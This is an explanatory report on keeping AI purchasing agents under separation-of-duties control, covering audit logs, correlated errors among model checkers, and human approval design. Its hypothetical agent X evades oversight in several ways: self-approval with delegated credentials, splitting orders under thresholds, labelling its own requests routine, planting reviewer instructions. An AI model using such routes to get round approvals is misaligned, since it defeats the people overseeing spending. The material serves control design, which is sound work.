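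where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of required events and $M$ is the number of those for which the company has a validated record. Suppose the bank statement lists 200 payments in August, and each should have a recorded request, approval and release. That makes 600 expected events. If the log contains all three for 198 payments and nothing for the other two, then $C=594/600=0.99$. But if the company uses its own log to count the payments, it finds 198, expects 594 events and calculates $C=1$. The two missing payments have disappeared from both halves of the fraction.

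A value of 1 covers only the events that somebody expected, so it doesn't prove that nothing else happened. X may still have exchanged messages with another agent outside the system.

Even a record that is very hard to alter can lack important fields. Gong and colleagues examined 1,193 apparent payments on Base, a public blockchain. Anyone can check the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and whether the payment went through, but the blockchain does not show which agent initiated the payment, who had authorised that agent or whether the buyer received anything in return.

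The controller field needs particular protection because X or Ines could enter a false value. The value is more reliable if it comes from the service that issues X's credentials, or from a gateway that all of X's calls must pass through, provided that Ines controls neither. Neither source helps if X can also log in with Mara's password. Brömme recommends keeping the people and systems that produce the evidence separate from those that carry out the work. A small company could use an outside service or give someone else the signing keys. If it uses another agent to audit the log, it also has to consider how independent that agent is.

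### Samples, continuous checks and prevention

Auditors have traditionally examined samples. In Fluxicon's *The Benefits of Process Mining in Auditing*, an auditor at KPMG contrasts a sample of 25 cases with an analysis of every case in a year. The Vienna auditors examined all 2,550 cases, according to Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023). A random sample of 25 would have had about a 1% chance of including the one faulty release above €20,000. A random sample of 25 from the bank's 10,000 lines would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one of the 21 breaches. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on large or unusual orders, but they need to know in advance what makes an order suspicious.

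A speaker at the BPM Conference said that testing every case produces more deviations than people can inspect by hand, so auditors must either sample the deviations or find a partly automatic way to separate exceptions from real anomalies. Sampling also remains useful for questions that a conflict rule cannot answer, such as whether an invoice was genuine.

A continuous check applies the rules to every new case as the records arrive. It can also show whether a control worked throughout the year. Jans and colleagues note that administrators can change the settings of business software, so a setting that is correct on the day of the audit may have been different earlier in the year.

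Both methods may find a breach only after the payment. X raised and approved request 7031 within a minute, but waited two weeks before paying. A nightly check would have found the breach of (s2,s3) in time to stop the payment, but not if X had paid immediately.

The treasury program can prevent the payment only if it runs the controller test before s4 and the earlier records are available and correct at that time. If the controller of s3 is unknown, the safe choice is to hold the payment. Gong and colleagues recommend planning a manual route in advance so that staff do not invent one during an outage. The manual route also needs records. The company should also keep comparing its log with the bank statement, because a payment that bypassed the treasury program would appear on the statement even if it was missing from the log.

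## Does splitting the work among several agents restore separation?

Agent X can complete a purchase alone because it operates three credentials, so an obvious remedy is to divide its work among several agents. Suppose X keeps the buying account and still creates suppliers and raises requests, while a new agent Y approves the requests and a new agent Z releases the payments. Each agent has one account, and no account holds a forbidden pair of permissions. X controls the first two steps, Y the third and Z the fourth, which satisfies all three conflict rules. Whether the duties are actually separate depends on who runs the agents and how similar their mistakes are.

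### Credentials, controllers and judgement

Different credentials, different controllers and independent judgement are separate conditions, and two agents, X and Y, can meet one without meeting the others. They have different credentials if each logs in with its own account. They have different controllers if nobody can direct both. They judge independently if Y is no more likely to miss a fault when X has missed it.

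Two agents with separate accounts may still share a good deal:

- **An administrator.** If Ines maintains both X and Y, she can direct both, as she could with X and P's agent.
- **A model.** If the model tends to accept a certain kind of forged letterhead, both agents will tend to accept it.
- **Instructions.** If both prompts contain the same outdated spending limit, Y will approve what X should never have requested.
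- **Data.** If Y compares a request with the supplier record that X created, a false account number in that record will match.
- **Tools.** If both read invoices through the same scanning software, a misread digit reaches both.

A common-cause error is a mistake that two parties both make for the same underlying reason. A shared administrator also undermines the separation of controllers, even when no error occurs.

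| Arrangement for requesting and approving | Different credentials | Different controllers | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X uses two accounts | Yes | No | No |
| X and Y run on one model, and Ines maintains both | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| X and Y run on one model, with separate administrators | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| X and Y run on different models, with separate administrators, but both rely on the supplier's invoice | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
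| As above, but Y also uses bank details that an employee confirmed by telephone | Yes | Yes | More likely |

A permission search can confirm only the first of the three conditions.

Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of AI governance software, describes a chain in which one agent drafts a payment instruction, another validates its format and a third submits whatever passes. Together they can pay anyone, although nobody granted them that authority. Kovrr gives no data, but the example shows that three agents can process a payment without any of them approving it, because checking a payment's format is not the same as deciding that the company owes the money. Kovrr's remedy is to forbid any chain of delegation from an agent that proposes to one that approves. The proposing agent could then no longer give the approving agent orders, but it could still influence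 that agent through the request it writes, which the approving agent has to read.

### How often both miss the same error

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the maker misses a fault, such as a false bank account on an invoice, and $p_B$ the probability that the checker misses it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss is

$$p_Ap_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

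The product $p_Ap_B$ is the probability that both parties miss a fault if their misses are independent. The other term is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation $\rho$ multiplied by the standard deviation of each. If maker and checker each miss 10% of faults, the product of the standard deviations is 0.09 and the formula becomes $0.01+0.09\rho$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both miss | Undetected among 1,000 faulty invoices | Share of the maker's misses that the checker catches |
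|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0% |

The checker misses 10% of faults in every row, so a company that tests Y on a random set of faulty invoices would get the same score whatever the value of $\rho$. To learn about $\rho$, it has to test Y on the invoices that X got wrong.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If every pair among $n$ reviewers has the same correlation, the effective number of independent reviewers is

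$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine reviewers with $\rho=0.5$ count as $9/(1+8\times0.5)=1.8$. However many the company adds, the figure cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

The formula comes from survey sampling and describes how much the average of the reviewers' judgements varies, not how likely they are to all miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compare two explanations for a correlation of about 0.44 when each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If the correlation comes from a shared flaw that defeats every reviewer at once, all nine miss 4.64% of faults, almost as many as two reviewers would. If some faults are simply harder to spot than others, all nine miss 0.94%. Data on pairs of reviewers fit both explanations equally well, so a company would have to test three or more reviewers together to determine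 which is correct.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured this correlation for language models, though not for purchase approvals. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models' votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote.

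Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks. People are not fully independent either, and human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a model's "error" on those items may only mean that it sided with a minority.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They drew on the same collection of questions, so this is not fully independent confirmation. They also found that the strongest models had been duplicating each other. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of these models with individually weaker ones raised their main measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

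*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, which compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor therefore helps less than one might hope, particularly if the company picks the best model from each. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how shared errors can weaken a vote among models. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

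*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some of the wrong answers they give most consistently. This exploratory comparison used only 46 questions, and the result was not statistically significant.

None of these figures estimates $\rho$ for invoices, because the tasks were mostly questions with a fixed list of answers, and the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer is not the correlation in the formula. Errors may be less correlated when an approval depends on comparing two numbers, and more correlated when it depends on a persuasive letter. Still, the studies make it unreasonable to assume that $\rho=0$ just because two agents use different brands of model. Every model in the studies read the same text, so the results cannot show how much a checker gains from a second source of information.

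### Models that check their own work

The cheapest arrangement is to use one model as both maker and checker, as when a company accepts Copilot's approval of code that Copilot wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it is presented as their own than when the same action appears without that attribution. In one test, the model took a risky step on a computer and then scored the risk in a follow-up question. It often gave a lower score than it did for the same step in a neutral setting. A company that must use one model for both roles should therefore at least run the check in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the model made the request.

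A fresh session does not remove a model's preference for familiar work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of openly available models, which compared pairs of answers. After allowing for the quality of the answers, they found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In 55.4% of the pairs, the verdict also reversed when the two answers changed places. A model that chooses between two suppliers' quotes faces this second problem, but an approver that looks at one request at a time does not.

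*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as checkers of worked solutions. For advanced reasoning models, checking their own solutions brought almost no gain, checking solutions from other models in the same family brought a little, and checking solutions from other families brought the most. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or another model in the same family had written it.

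Self-checking is sometimes useful. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), one model with seven billion parameters ranked its correct answers to science questions above its incorrect ones about 89% of the time, compared with 56% for a score based on the probability it assigned to its own wording. Another model of similar size was much worse at checking itself. A self-check may therefore be a useful quality measure if the company has tested that model on that task, but one controller still decides both steps.

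### Grading the independence of a check

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes and take the lowest grade as the overall result. They argue that auditors should stop treating independence as a yes-or-no matter.

| Axis | Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
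| Substrate | Which technical components do auditor and agent share? | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | No shared AI component, and a separate path to the data |
| Evidence | Who could have falsified the records? | The agent supplies its own account | Even the provider could not invent them unnoticed |

The principal axis corresponds roughly to having different controllers, and the substrate axis to independent judgement. Giving the auditor its own account does not by itself raise any of the three grades.

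They apply the scale to an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and reports exceptions. In one arrangement, the agent certifies its own work, which earns 0 on every axis. In another, an internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. This earns 1 for principal and 1 for evidence but 0 for substrate, so the overall grade is still 0. In the best of their three main arrangements, an outside firm uses another vendor's model together with a fixed matching rule, and special hardware protects the records. The overall grade is limited to 2 because the company still pays the firm that audits it.

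Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal team with the second agent would detect and report 5.9% of the faults that the logs can reveal. They derived this figure from parameters they chose, and nobody tested an agent. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses are common to both, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports a fault it has caught with probability 0.6, which gives $0.6\times9.9\%=5.9\%$. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out faults that the human auditors would find themselves.

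Some of the comparisons are more useful than the percentages. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same AI model family as the audited agent does much worse than an internal team with a different AI model and well-protected records. This result depends on the same assumptions as the percentages, but the reasoning is sound, because an auditor with no ties to the company can still share the agent's blind spots. Taking the lowest grade also has a drawback, because it rates the internal audit the same as the agent's self-certification, even though the audit detects some faults and the self-certification adds no check.

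### A model checker on simulated hospital records

The best test of a checker that acts before each step comes from medicine. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents write summaries, draft reports and status entries for invented patients. Of the 91 task versions, 43 included a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. These documents contained no hidden instructions. Each agent completed all 91 versions under each of three sets of safeguards, for 1,638 runs in total.

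| Safeguards before each action | Runs with a serious error, averaged over the agents |
|---|---|
| Permissions and basic system checks | 19.4% |
| The same, plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| The same, plus the rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

The rules alone reduced the rate of serious errors in the misleading versions by 2.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval includes zero. Adding the model checker reduced the rate by another 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.3. With both in place, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a serious error.

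The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and did so as often when they went on to make a serious error as when they did not. Of the false statements they wrote, 58% cited it as the source. The checker could read all the sources available to the agent, including the misleading document, but had nothing outside those sources to test it against.

The researchers then replaced the checker for two of the six agents. The original was Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model that they ran locally, and one of the six agents used the same model. The replacement was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model from another company. Serious errors rose by 2.1 points (interval −4.3 to +8.4), though they should have fallen if a weak or related checker had been the main problem. The new checker blocked 135 actions instead of 240, and a similar share of its blocks was justified (28%,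 compared with 32%). Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors came from false information that looked well supported, not from a checker that was too weak. That is plausible, but the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile improvement, and the test covered only two agents and one run.

The study resembles a business approval in that an agent writes to a record others will rely on, a second model can stop it, and a document may be false without looking false. Role permissions were in force throughout but did not prevent the errors, because an agent can write a wrong statement in a field it is allowed to edit. However, no run involved money or deliberate fraud, and the researchers did not measure the correlation between agent and checker. The rates come from synthetic cases in German and should not serve as forecasts for a finance department.

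### Eleven agents with separate roles

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, simulated a company that is closer to the arrangement with X, Y and Z. It has 11 agents in six departments. Eight do operational work such as handling support tickets and personnel cases, and three give approvals for finance, legal and procurement. Each agent has its own tools and identity token, and the servers reject calls without a valid token. The approval agents can only read documents and cannot change business records.

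Access control of this kind is evidently feasible, but completing the work was harder. The best of 12 models completed 62% of the 300 tasks. On operational tasks with several stages, it passed 78% of the stages but completed only half of the tasks, because one bad handoff was enough to spoil the result. The best score was 80% on single approvals and 40% on approvals with several stages.

When agents could not find a record they were supposed to update, they sometimes created a new one. This recurring failure would be serious in purchasing, because an agent that searched for a supplier under the wrong identifier could leave the company with two records for that supplier, possibly with different bank accounts.

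The benchmark provides less evidence about separation than its design suggests. The approval agents decide prepared cases against written policies and do not review the operational agents' work, so the scores do not show how often an approver catches an operational agent's mistake. Yu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, apparently with that model in every role, so the agents have separate credentials but may be prone to common-cause errors. They also do not run the same tasks with a single agent, which would be necessary to show how much dividing the work lowered the scores.

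### What gets lost between agents

Li and Wang (2026) make that comparison in *Governance at the Boundary*. Their agents carried out a bank's checks on new customers, which included looking for sanctions and hidden owners. In one design a single agent did the whole job, in another three agents worked in sequence, and in a third a coordinating agent assigned parts to others. Agents in the two divided designs saw only the summaries they received from each other. The researchers counted how often agents found a fact that mattered under the bank's rules but then dropped it from the summaries.

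| Model | One agent | Three in sequence | Coordinator with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single-agent figures are zero by definition, because a single agent has no other agent to hand a summary to. The counts are small, both models are old by late 2026 standards, and only 8 of 596 runs met every requirement of the test. The large difference between the two models suggests that better models lose much less.

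The harm depended on which fact was lost. The deciding agent let through a customer it should have reported when a warning about a hidden owner disappeared, and reported an innocent customer when the evidence clearing them disappeared. In the purchase example, X might learn that a supplier has changed its bank account and leave this out of the request. Y would then approve the request without the one fact that should have made it suspicious, even though both agents had followed their instructions.

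Dividing the work also has benefits. Z does not need to read invoices, so a sentence hidden in an invoice cannot instruct it directly. Separate agents can have separate administrators, and each can have an identity that the ordinary permission search handles correctly. With the weaker of Li and Wang's models, the coordinator and its helpers uncovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent. At each handoff, ordinary code can also restrict what the next agent may do. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a design in which code discards any attempt to widen an agent's authority when a task passes to it, and applies the strictest limit where branches of the work rejoin.

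Code can also protect the requirements. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had one agent turn a user's request into a list of exact, checkable requirements. Software then signed the list, so that any later change could be detected, and compared the final decision with it. When the researchers altered requirements in transit, the signed version never led to a decision that broke an original requirement. An unsigned list did so in 79% of runs, because the software enforced the altered requirement. But the signed system refused to act in almost every altered case. In normal conditions, it also refused 40% of the time with the smallest model, and with two larger models it let slightly more violations through than a plain structured message did.

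The process was still vulnerable before the signature. A single malicious line that the first agent read while drawing up its list raised the rate of bad decisions from 15% to 38% with one model and from 17% to 97% with another. In the purchase example, X could likewise sign a request that already contains a false account number.

### A fixed rule instead of a second model

The company does not need a model for much of what Y is supposed to check. Many companies use a three-way match, which releases a payment only if the order, the goods receipt and the invoice agree. Suppose the company orders 20 laptops, the warehouse records 18, and the supplier bills for 20. However the invoice is worded, the rule holds the payment because the supplier has billed for two more laptops than the warehouse recorded.

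Chen and colleagues compared a rule and a model as checks on the same decisions. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the rule caught 79% and the model 59%. The rule also raised fewer false alarms and used less computing. This result comes from their smallest model, and a second one produced only four such decisions, too few to compare. The rule missed some decisions because the lists of requirements it checked against were already wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no bad decision got through.

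A three-way match depends on its inputs in the same way. It works in the laptop example because a warehouse worker counted the boxes. If X places the order, records the receipt and enters the invoice, the rule compares three entries by one agent and will usually find that they agree. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that any fixed check, though it does not use the agent's model, may receive its data by the same path, and that its author may have misunderstood the requirement in the same way as whoever set up the agent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

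A rule also checks only what it specifies. The match will not detect that nobody needed the laptops, that £900 was too much, or that a consulting invoice has no delivery to compare it with. This probably explains why the fixed rules in the radiology study achieved so little. They could confirm that a cited document existed and was current, but not that it was right. A model can at least flag a consulting invoice for work the company normally does itself.

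The two checks can therefore divide the work. The rule checks whether the documents match and whether an employee has confirmed the account. The model reads what the rule cannot interpret, and it can hold a payment but cannot release one or override the matching result. The rule still applies if a request deceives the model, but an overcautious model would delay legitimate payments. In the radiology study, about two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, and the agents could revise their entries and try again. A supplier's payment should not go through merely because X has reworded the request, so someone outside the chain of agents would have to review each payment the model held.

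## When does a human approval count as a separate duty?

A human approval counts as a separate duty only if the approver could have decided differently and stopped the payment. A name in the approval field does not prove this, because X approved request 7031 in Mara's name using her delegated credential. Suppose Mara has since disconnected X and decides every request herself, and the clerk P releases the payments. X then asks her to approve £18,000 for 20 laptops.

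### Five conditions

Her approval is independent if five conditions hold:

1. She did not start the request.
2. She can refuse it, and her refusal holds.
3. She sees evidence that X did not select or summarise alone.
4. She has the time and competence to judge it.
5. The payment that goes out is the one she approved.

The table compares two versions of her approval screen. The first shows one line from X: "20 laptops, existing supplier, 4% below last year's price, within budget." The second gives her the quotation and the supplier record.

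| Condition | One-line summary | Quotation and supplier record |
|---|---|---|
| Did not start the request | Met, if X or a colleague started it | Same |
| Can refuse | Met, if P cannot pay without her approval | Same |
| Independent evidence | Not met, because every fact comes from X | Partly met, because X created the record and may have chosen the quotation |
| Time and competence | She has time to read it but little to judge | Met, if she has several minutes and knows laptop prices |
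| Same object | Not met, because the line gives no amount or bank account | Met, if the treasury program pays only the amount and account on her screen |

The first condition depends on who wanted the purchase. If Mara told X to order the laptops, she is the requester, even though the request came from the buying account. Her role is less clear if she only wrote the rule that makes X reorder laptops when stock runs low. The cautious approach is to treat those orders as hers too and have someone else approve them.

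The second condition fails if X can take a refused request to another manager. Someone may also be able to override the refusal later. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that a reviewer who requests changes must normally approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. But if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the project restricts who may do so. A purchasing system should keep Mara's refusal attached to the request, including any reworded version, and let only a named person overrule it. Mara also needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it, and she has little reason to refuse if she is blamed for every late delivery but never for a bad purchase.

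### GitHub's rule on who may approve an agent's code

The GitHub rule mentioned earlier applies the first condition to a coding agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if someone asks Copilot for a change, their approval does not count towards the number that the repository (a project's store of code) requires. A repository that requires two approvals needs two reviewers besides the requester. An earlier version of the instructions adds that the requester can still submit an approval.

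Treating the requester and the agent as one party makes sense because the agent acts on the requester's instructions. GitHub applies the same reasoning to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. It attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. By this reasoning, Mara could not approve orders that result from her own reorder rule.

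The rule's scope is limited in several ways:

- It matters only where the repository requires approvals. Elsewhere a human still has to review and merge Copilot's work, but that human can be the requester.
- It covers agents that work on GitHub. GitHub places outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex under the same protections and limitations as Copilot's. An agent on a programmer's own computer may instead submit its work under the programmer's name, but then the programmer counts as the author and cannot approve it either.
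- It does not automatically exclude a reviewer who has changed the code. A project can separately require approval from someone other than the last person to add changes. In the purchase example, if Mara raises the order to 25 laptops before approving it, she has partly become the requester, and someone else should approve the new version.
- It cannot ensure that the second reviewer is the person named on the account. Charlie Labs, a software vendor, advises projects to keep the required review team human-only and to protect the human members' credentials.

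Even a real second reviewer may approve without reading the code. GitHub calls the person who started the agent the first-line reviewer and says that the approver shares responsibility for the result. Sharing responsibility gives the approver a reason to look carefully, but the system records only the approval, not whether the approver read the code.

A company that counts Copilot's review as an approval should also check where Copilot's review instructions come from. GitHub says Copilot reads them from the branch that contains the proposed change. The change can therefore include new instructions for its own reviewer. GitHub recommends requiring human review of any change to the files that hold these instructions.

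### Evidence that did not come from the agent

X's one-line summary could be entirely true and the payment could still be wrong, for example because the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. The quotation and the supplier record help, but both depend partly on X. If three suppliers sent quotations, X may have attached only one. X also entered the bank account in the supplier record, so the record cannot confirm that the account is right.

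Mara therefore needs evidence that has not passed through X. She could open the mailbox that receives all the quotations, or look at the record's history, which shows who entered the bank details and when. P could ring the supplier on a number from an old contract. A repeat order from a supplier the company has paid for years may need only one of these checks.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. This is better than showing the action alone, but the reasoning is still X's argument for its own request, and whoever chooses the key factors can influence the decision. Ordinary code could fill in the most important parts of the screen directly from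 the company's records, so that a line such as "bank details changed yesterday by the buying account" would appear whether or not X thought it relevant.

A preview can also come from the tool that carries out the action. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe business software in which a tool first performs a dry run and reports what would change. The dry run could show Mara that the company would send £18,000 to an account ending 4410, but not whether the account belongs to the supplier or whether anybody needs the laptops.

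### How the approval step works

An approval step has to interrupt X's work, since merely instructing X to wait for Mara is not enough. For the laptops, the step could work as follows:

1. X proposes the purchase, and software that X cannot change determines that it needs approval.
2. The software pauses the run and stores the proposed action with its parameters, such as the supplier, amount, bank account and invoice number.
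3. It sends the stored proposal to an eligible approver. This excludes whoever started or edited the request, and anyone who directs X.
4. The approver logs in personally, examines the stored proposal and the evidence, and approves or refuses.
5. If the approver agrees, the treasury program compares the payment with the stored proposal and releases it only if they match.

Pan and Hou's system implements the core of this sequence. It suspends a risky request, saves a snapshot of its parameters, asks for approval and resumes the request only if approval arrives. They report using their design in a production system with 85 tools in six business areas.

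In AWS Step Functions, a service for running workflows, the paused workflow issues a token that identifies the waiting task. A separate approval application shows the proposal to the reviewer, then returns the token with a success or failure message. The application holds the credentials for sending that message, so the company has to keep them away from X. If X could send the success message, the purchase would continue without Mara, and X would again control both the request and its approval.

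AWS also offers a simpler method in which the agent pauses while the application prompts its user to confirm an action. AWS recommends this where the user is also the approver. The pause may catch a mistake, but if a clerk asks X for laptops and then confirms the order, the same person has made both decisions, so the company still needs a second person to approve the order.

The process also needs a rule for requests that no reviewer answers. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or to management, or the system falls back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, X could get a purchase through without review by sending it late on a Friday.

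### Why an approval should lapse

Mara's approval is a judgement about one particular purchase. If X changes the bank account or changes the amount to £21,000, nobody has judged the new version, so the approval should lapse. Jing likewise makes each approval single-use and ties it to the exact content that will run.

The stored request must contain the supplier's bank account number as well as the supplier number. Suppose it names supplier 884 but not the account. If someone changes the account in the supplier record after Mara approves, the request and any hash calculated from it stay the same, and the treasury program will send the money to an account she never saw.

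GitHub has an option for a similar problem in code review. It records how the proposed code differs from the existing code when a reviewer approves, and dismisses the approval if those differences later change. They can change without anyone editing the proposal, for example when someone merges a related change into the main code. Some projects avoid the repeated reviews by requiring only that someone other than the last contributor has approved. GitHub considers dismissing old approvals safer for projects worried about people adding unapproved content to an approved change.

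If X could use the approval twice, it could pay £18,000 twice, perhaps because the bank's confirmation arrived late and X treated the first payment as failed. The treasury program should therefore mark the approval as used when it sends the payment. It also needs to recognise retries, so that a broken connection does not leave the company unsure whether to pay again. In Pan and Hou's design, each request that changes data carries a key that lets the tool recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice.

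An approval can cover exact content without separating duties. On npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, developers can upload a new version to a holding area, where a maintainer can inspect it. The version becomes public only after a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An automated build without access to that factor can upload a version but cannot approve it. However, npm's instructions do not require the uploader and approver to be different people. npm also lets a maintainer approve up to 100 package versions with one confirmation and one login check, even if the maintainer has inspected none of them.

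### How carefully do people check an AI's work?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied how people use AI predictions in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. These findings are a reason for Mara to look at the quotation before she sees X's recommendation, though the experiment did not involve purchasing.

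*Bias in the Loop* used a task closer to hers. It showed 2,784 participants tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to check values that an AI had extracted, accepting each one or flagging it as incorrect. The paper warns that reviewing AI suggestions can trigger cognitive biases that make people perform worse. The task resembles checking an invoice total against the invoice. It is easier than an approval in two respects, because the participants had the source in front of them and did not have to decide whether a company should spend money.

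Expertise may not be enough either. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) discusses a randomised experiment on labelling, which appeared in June 2026 as *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* A researcher on the project said that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) raise a related concern from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They note that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow. Their evidence is qualitative and does not show how often a reviewer would catch such mistakes.

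AWS warns that sending every action to a human causes fatigue and rubber-stamp approvals, but gives no figures. A company's own approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose Mara receives 500 requests in a month and 10 are faulty. She approves 98% whether she refuses exactly those 10 or misses them all and refuses 10 good requests instead.

The company can learn more by testing her with requests it knows to be faulty, while a safeguard outside her screen blocks payment. If she refuses 15 out of 20, her estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%. As with a model checker, the test should include the kinds of fault that X tends to miss. The company can also record how long she takes and whether she opens the quotation. A two-second approval is a bad sign, but keeping the quotation open for five minutes does not prove that she read it.

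### Reviewing everything or only the risky cases

Suppose Mara has ten hours a month for approvals and receives 600 requests. If she reviews them all, she has one minute for each. If she reviews only the 60 requests worth £5,000 or more, she has ten minutes for each, which may be enough to open the quotation and look at the bank details. But if the other 540 requests average £400, the company then spends £216,000 a month without human approval.

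AWS recommends basing approval requirements on risk. Its suggested baseline lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applies stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or a separate channel, to actions such as financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. In the purchase example, X could collect quotations without approval, but a change to a supplier's bank details would need it even if no payment was due. A rule based only on transaction value would miss that change.

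Another option is to have people review the cases in which the AI is unsure. In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that the best policy in their setting automates cases where the AI is confident and sends uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. Confidence can be informative. Pan and Hou report a 91% success rate for tools with confidence scores above 0.8, compared with 48% for tools below 0.6. But 91% still leaves about one failure in eleven. More importantly, the policy is designed to classify cases accurately and does not address fraud. A good forgery may make X more confident, and X would then handle it without a second person checking.

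The agent must not decide how risky its own request is. If X can mark a purchase as "routine", it can bypass Mara. AWS advises against relying on a language model to set the risk level if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could cause the model to choose a low level. It recommends fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check again.

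Fixed rules can still fail if X supplies the facts they use. If a rule sends every new supplier to Mara, for example, X could avoid it by changing the bank account of an existing supplier. A better rule would depend on whether the payment records show that the company has paid that bank account before.

X can also split an order to stay below a threshold, and some risk rules would even assign the smaller orders a lower risk level. Pan and Hou's system raises the risk by one level for a batch of more than five items and lowers it by one level for an action on exactly one entity. If no other factors apply, a medium-risk action on six items becomes high-risk as one batch, but each of six separate actions is low-risk. None of the seven factors in their table depends on earlier requests, so a company that used such a table would need another rule to catch the split.

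To stop a split order before payment, the company can apply the threshold to the kind of 30-day total that an analyst would use to find one afterwards. Let $v$ be the value of the new order, $V$ the total of the orders to the same bank account in the last 30 days that nobody has reviewed, and $L$ the limit. The order goes to Mara if

$$v+V\geq L.$$

With a limit of £5,000, the first order for £4,500 passes, but the second brings the total to £9,000 and goes to Mara for review. Adding up orders by bank account also catches a purchase split between several supplier names that share an account. X could still spend almost £50,000 without review by using ten different accounts, so Mara should always review the first payment to any new account.

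Random checks can cover what remains. If the company reviews 10% of small orders, each chosen independently, the chance of reviewing at least one of four parts of a split order is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. That chance is low for a single fraud but grows with repeated attempts. Software outside X's control should choose the orders after X has submitted them, so that X cannot predict which ones Mara will see.

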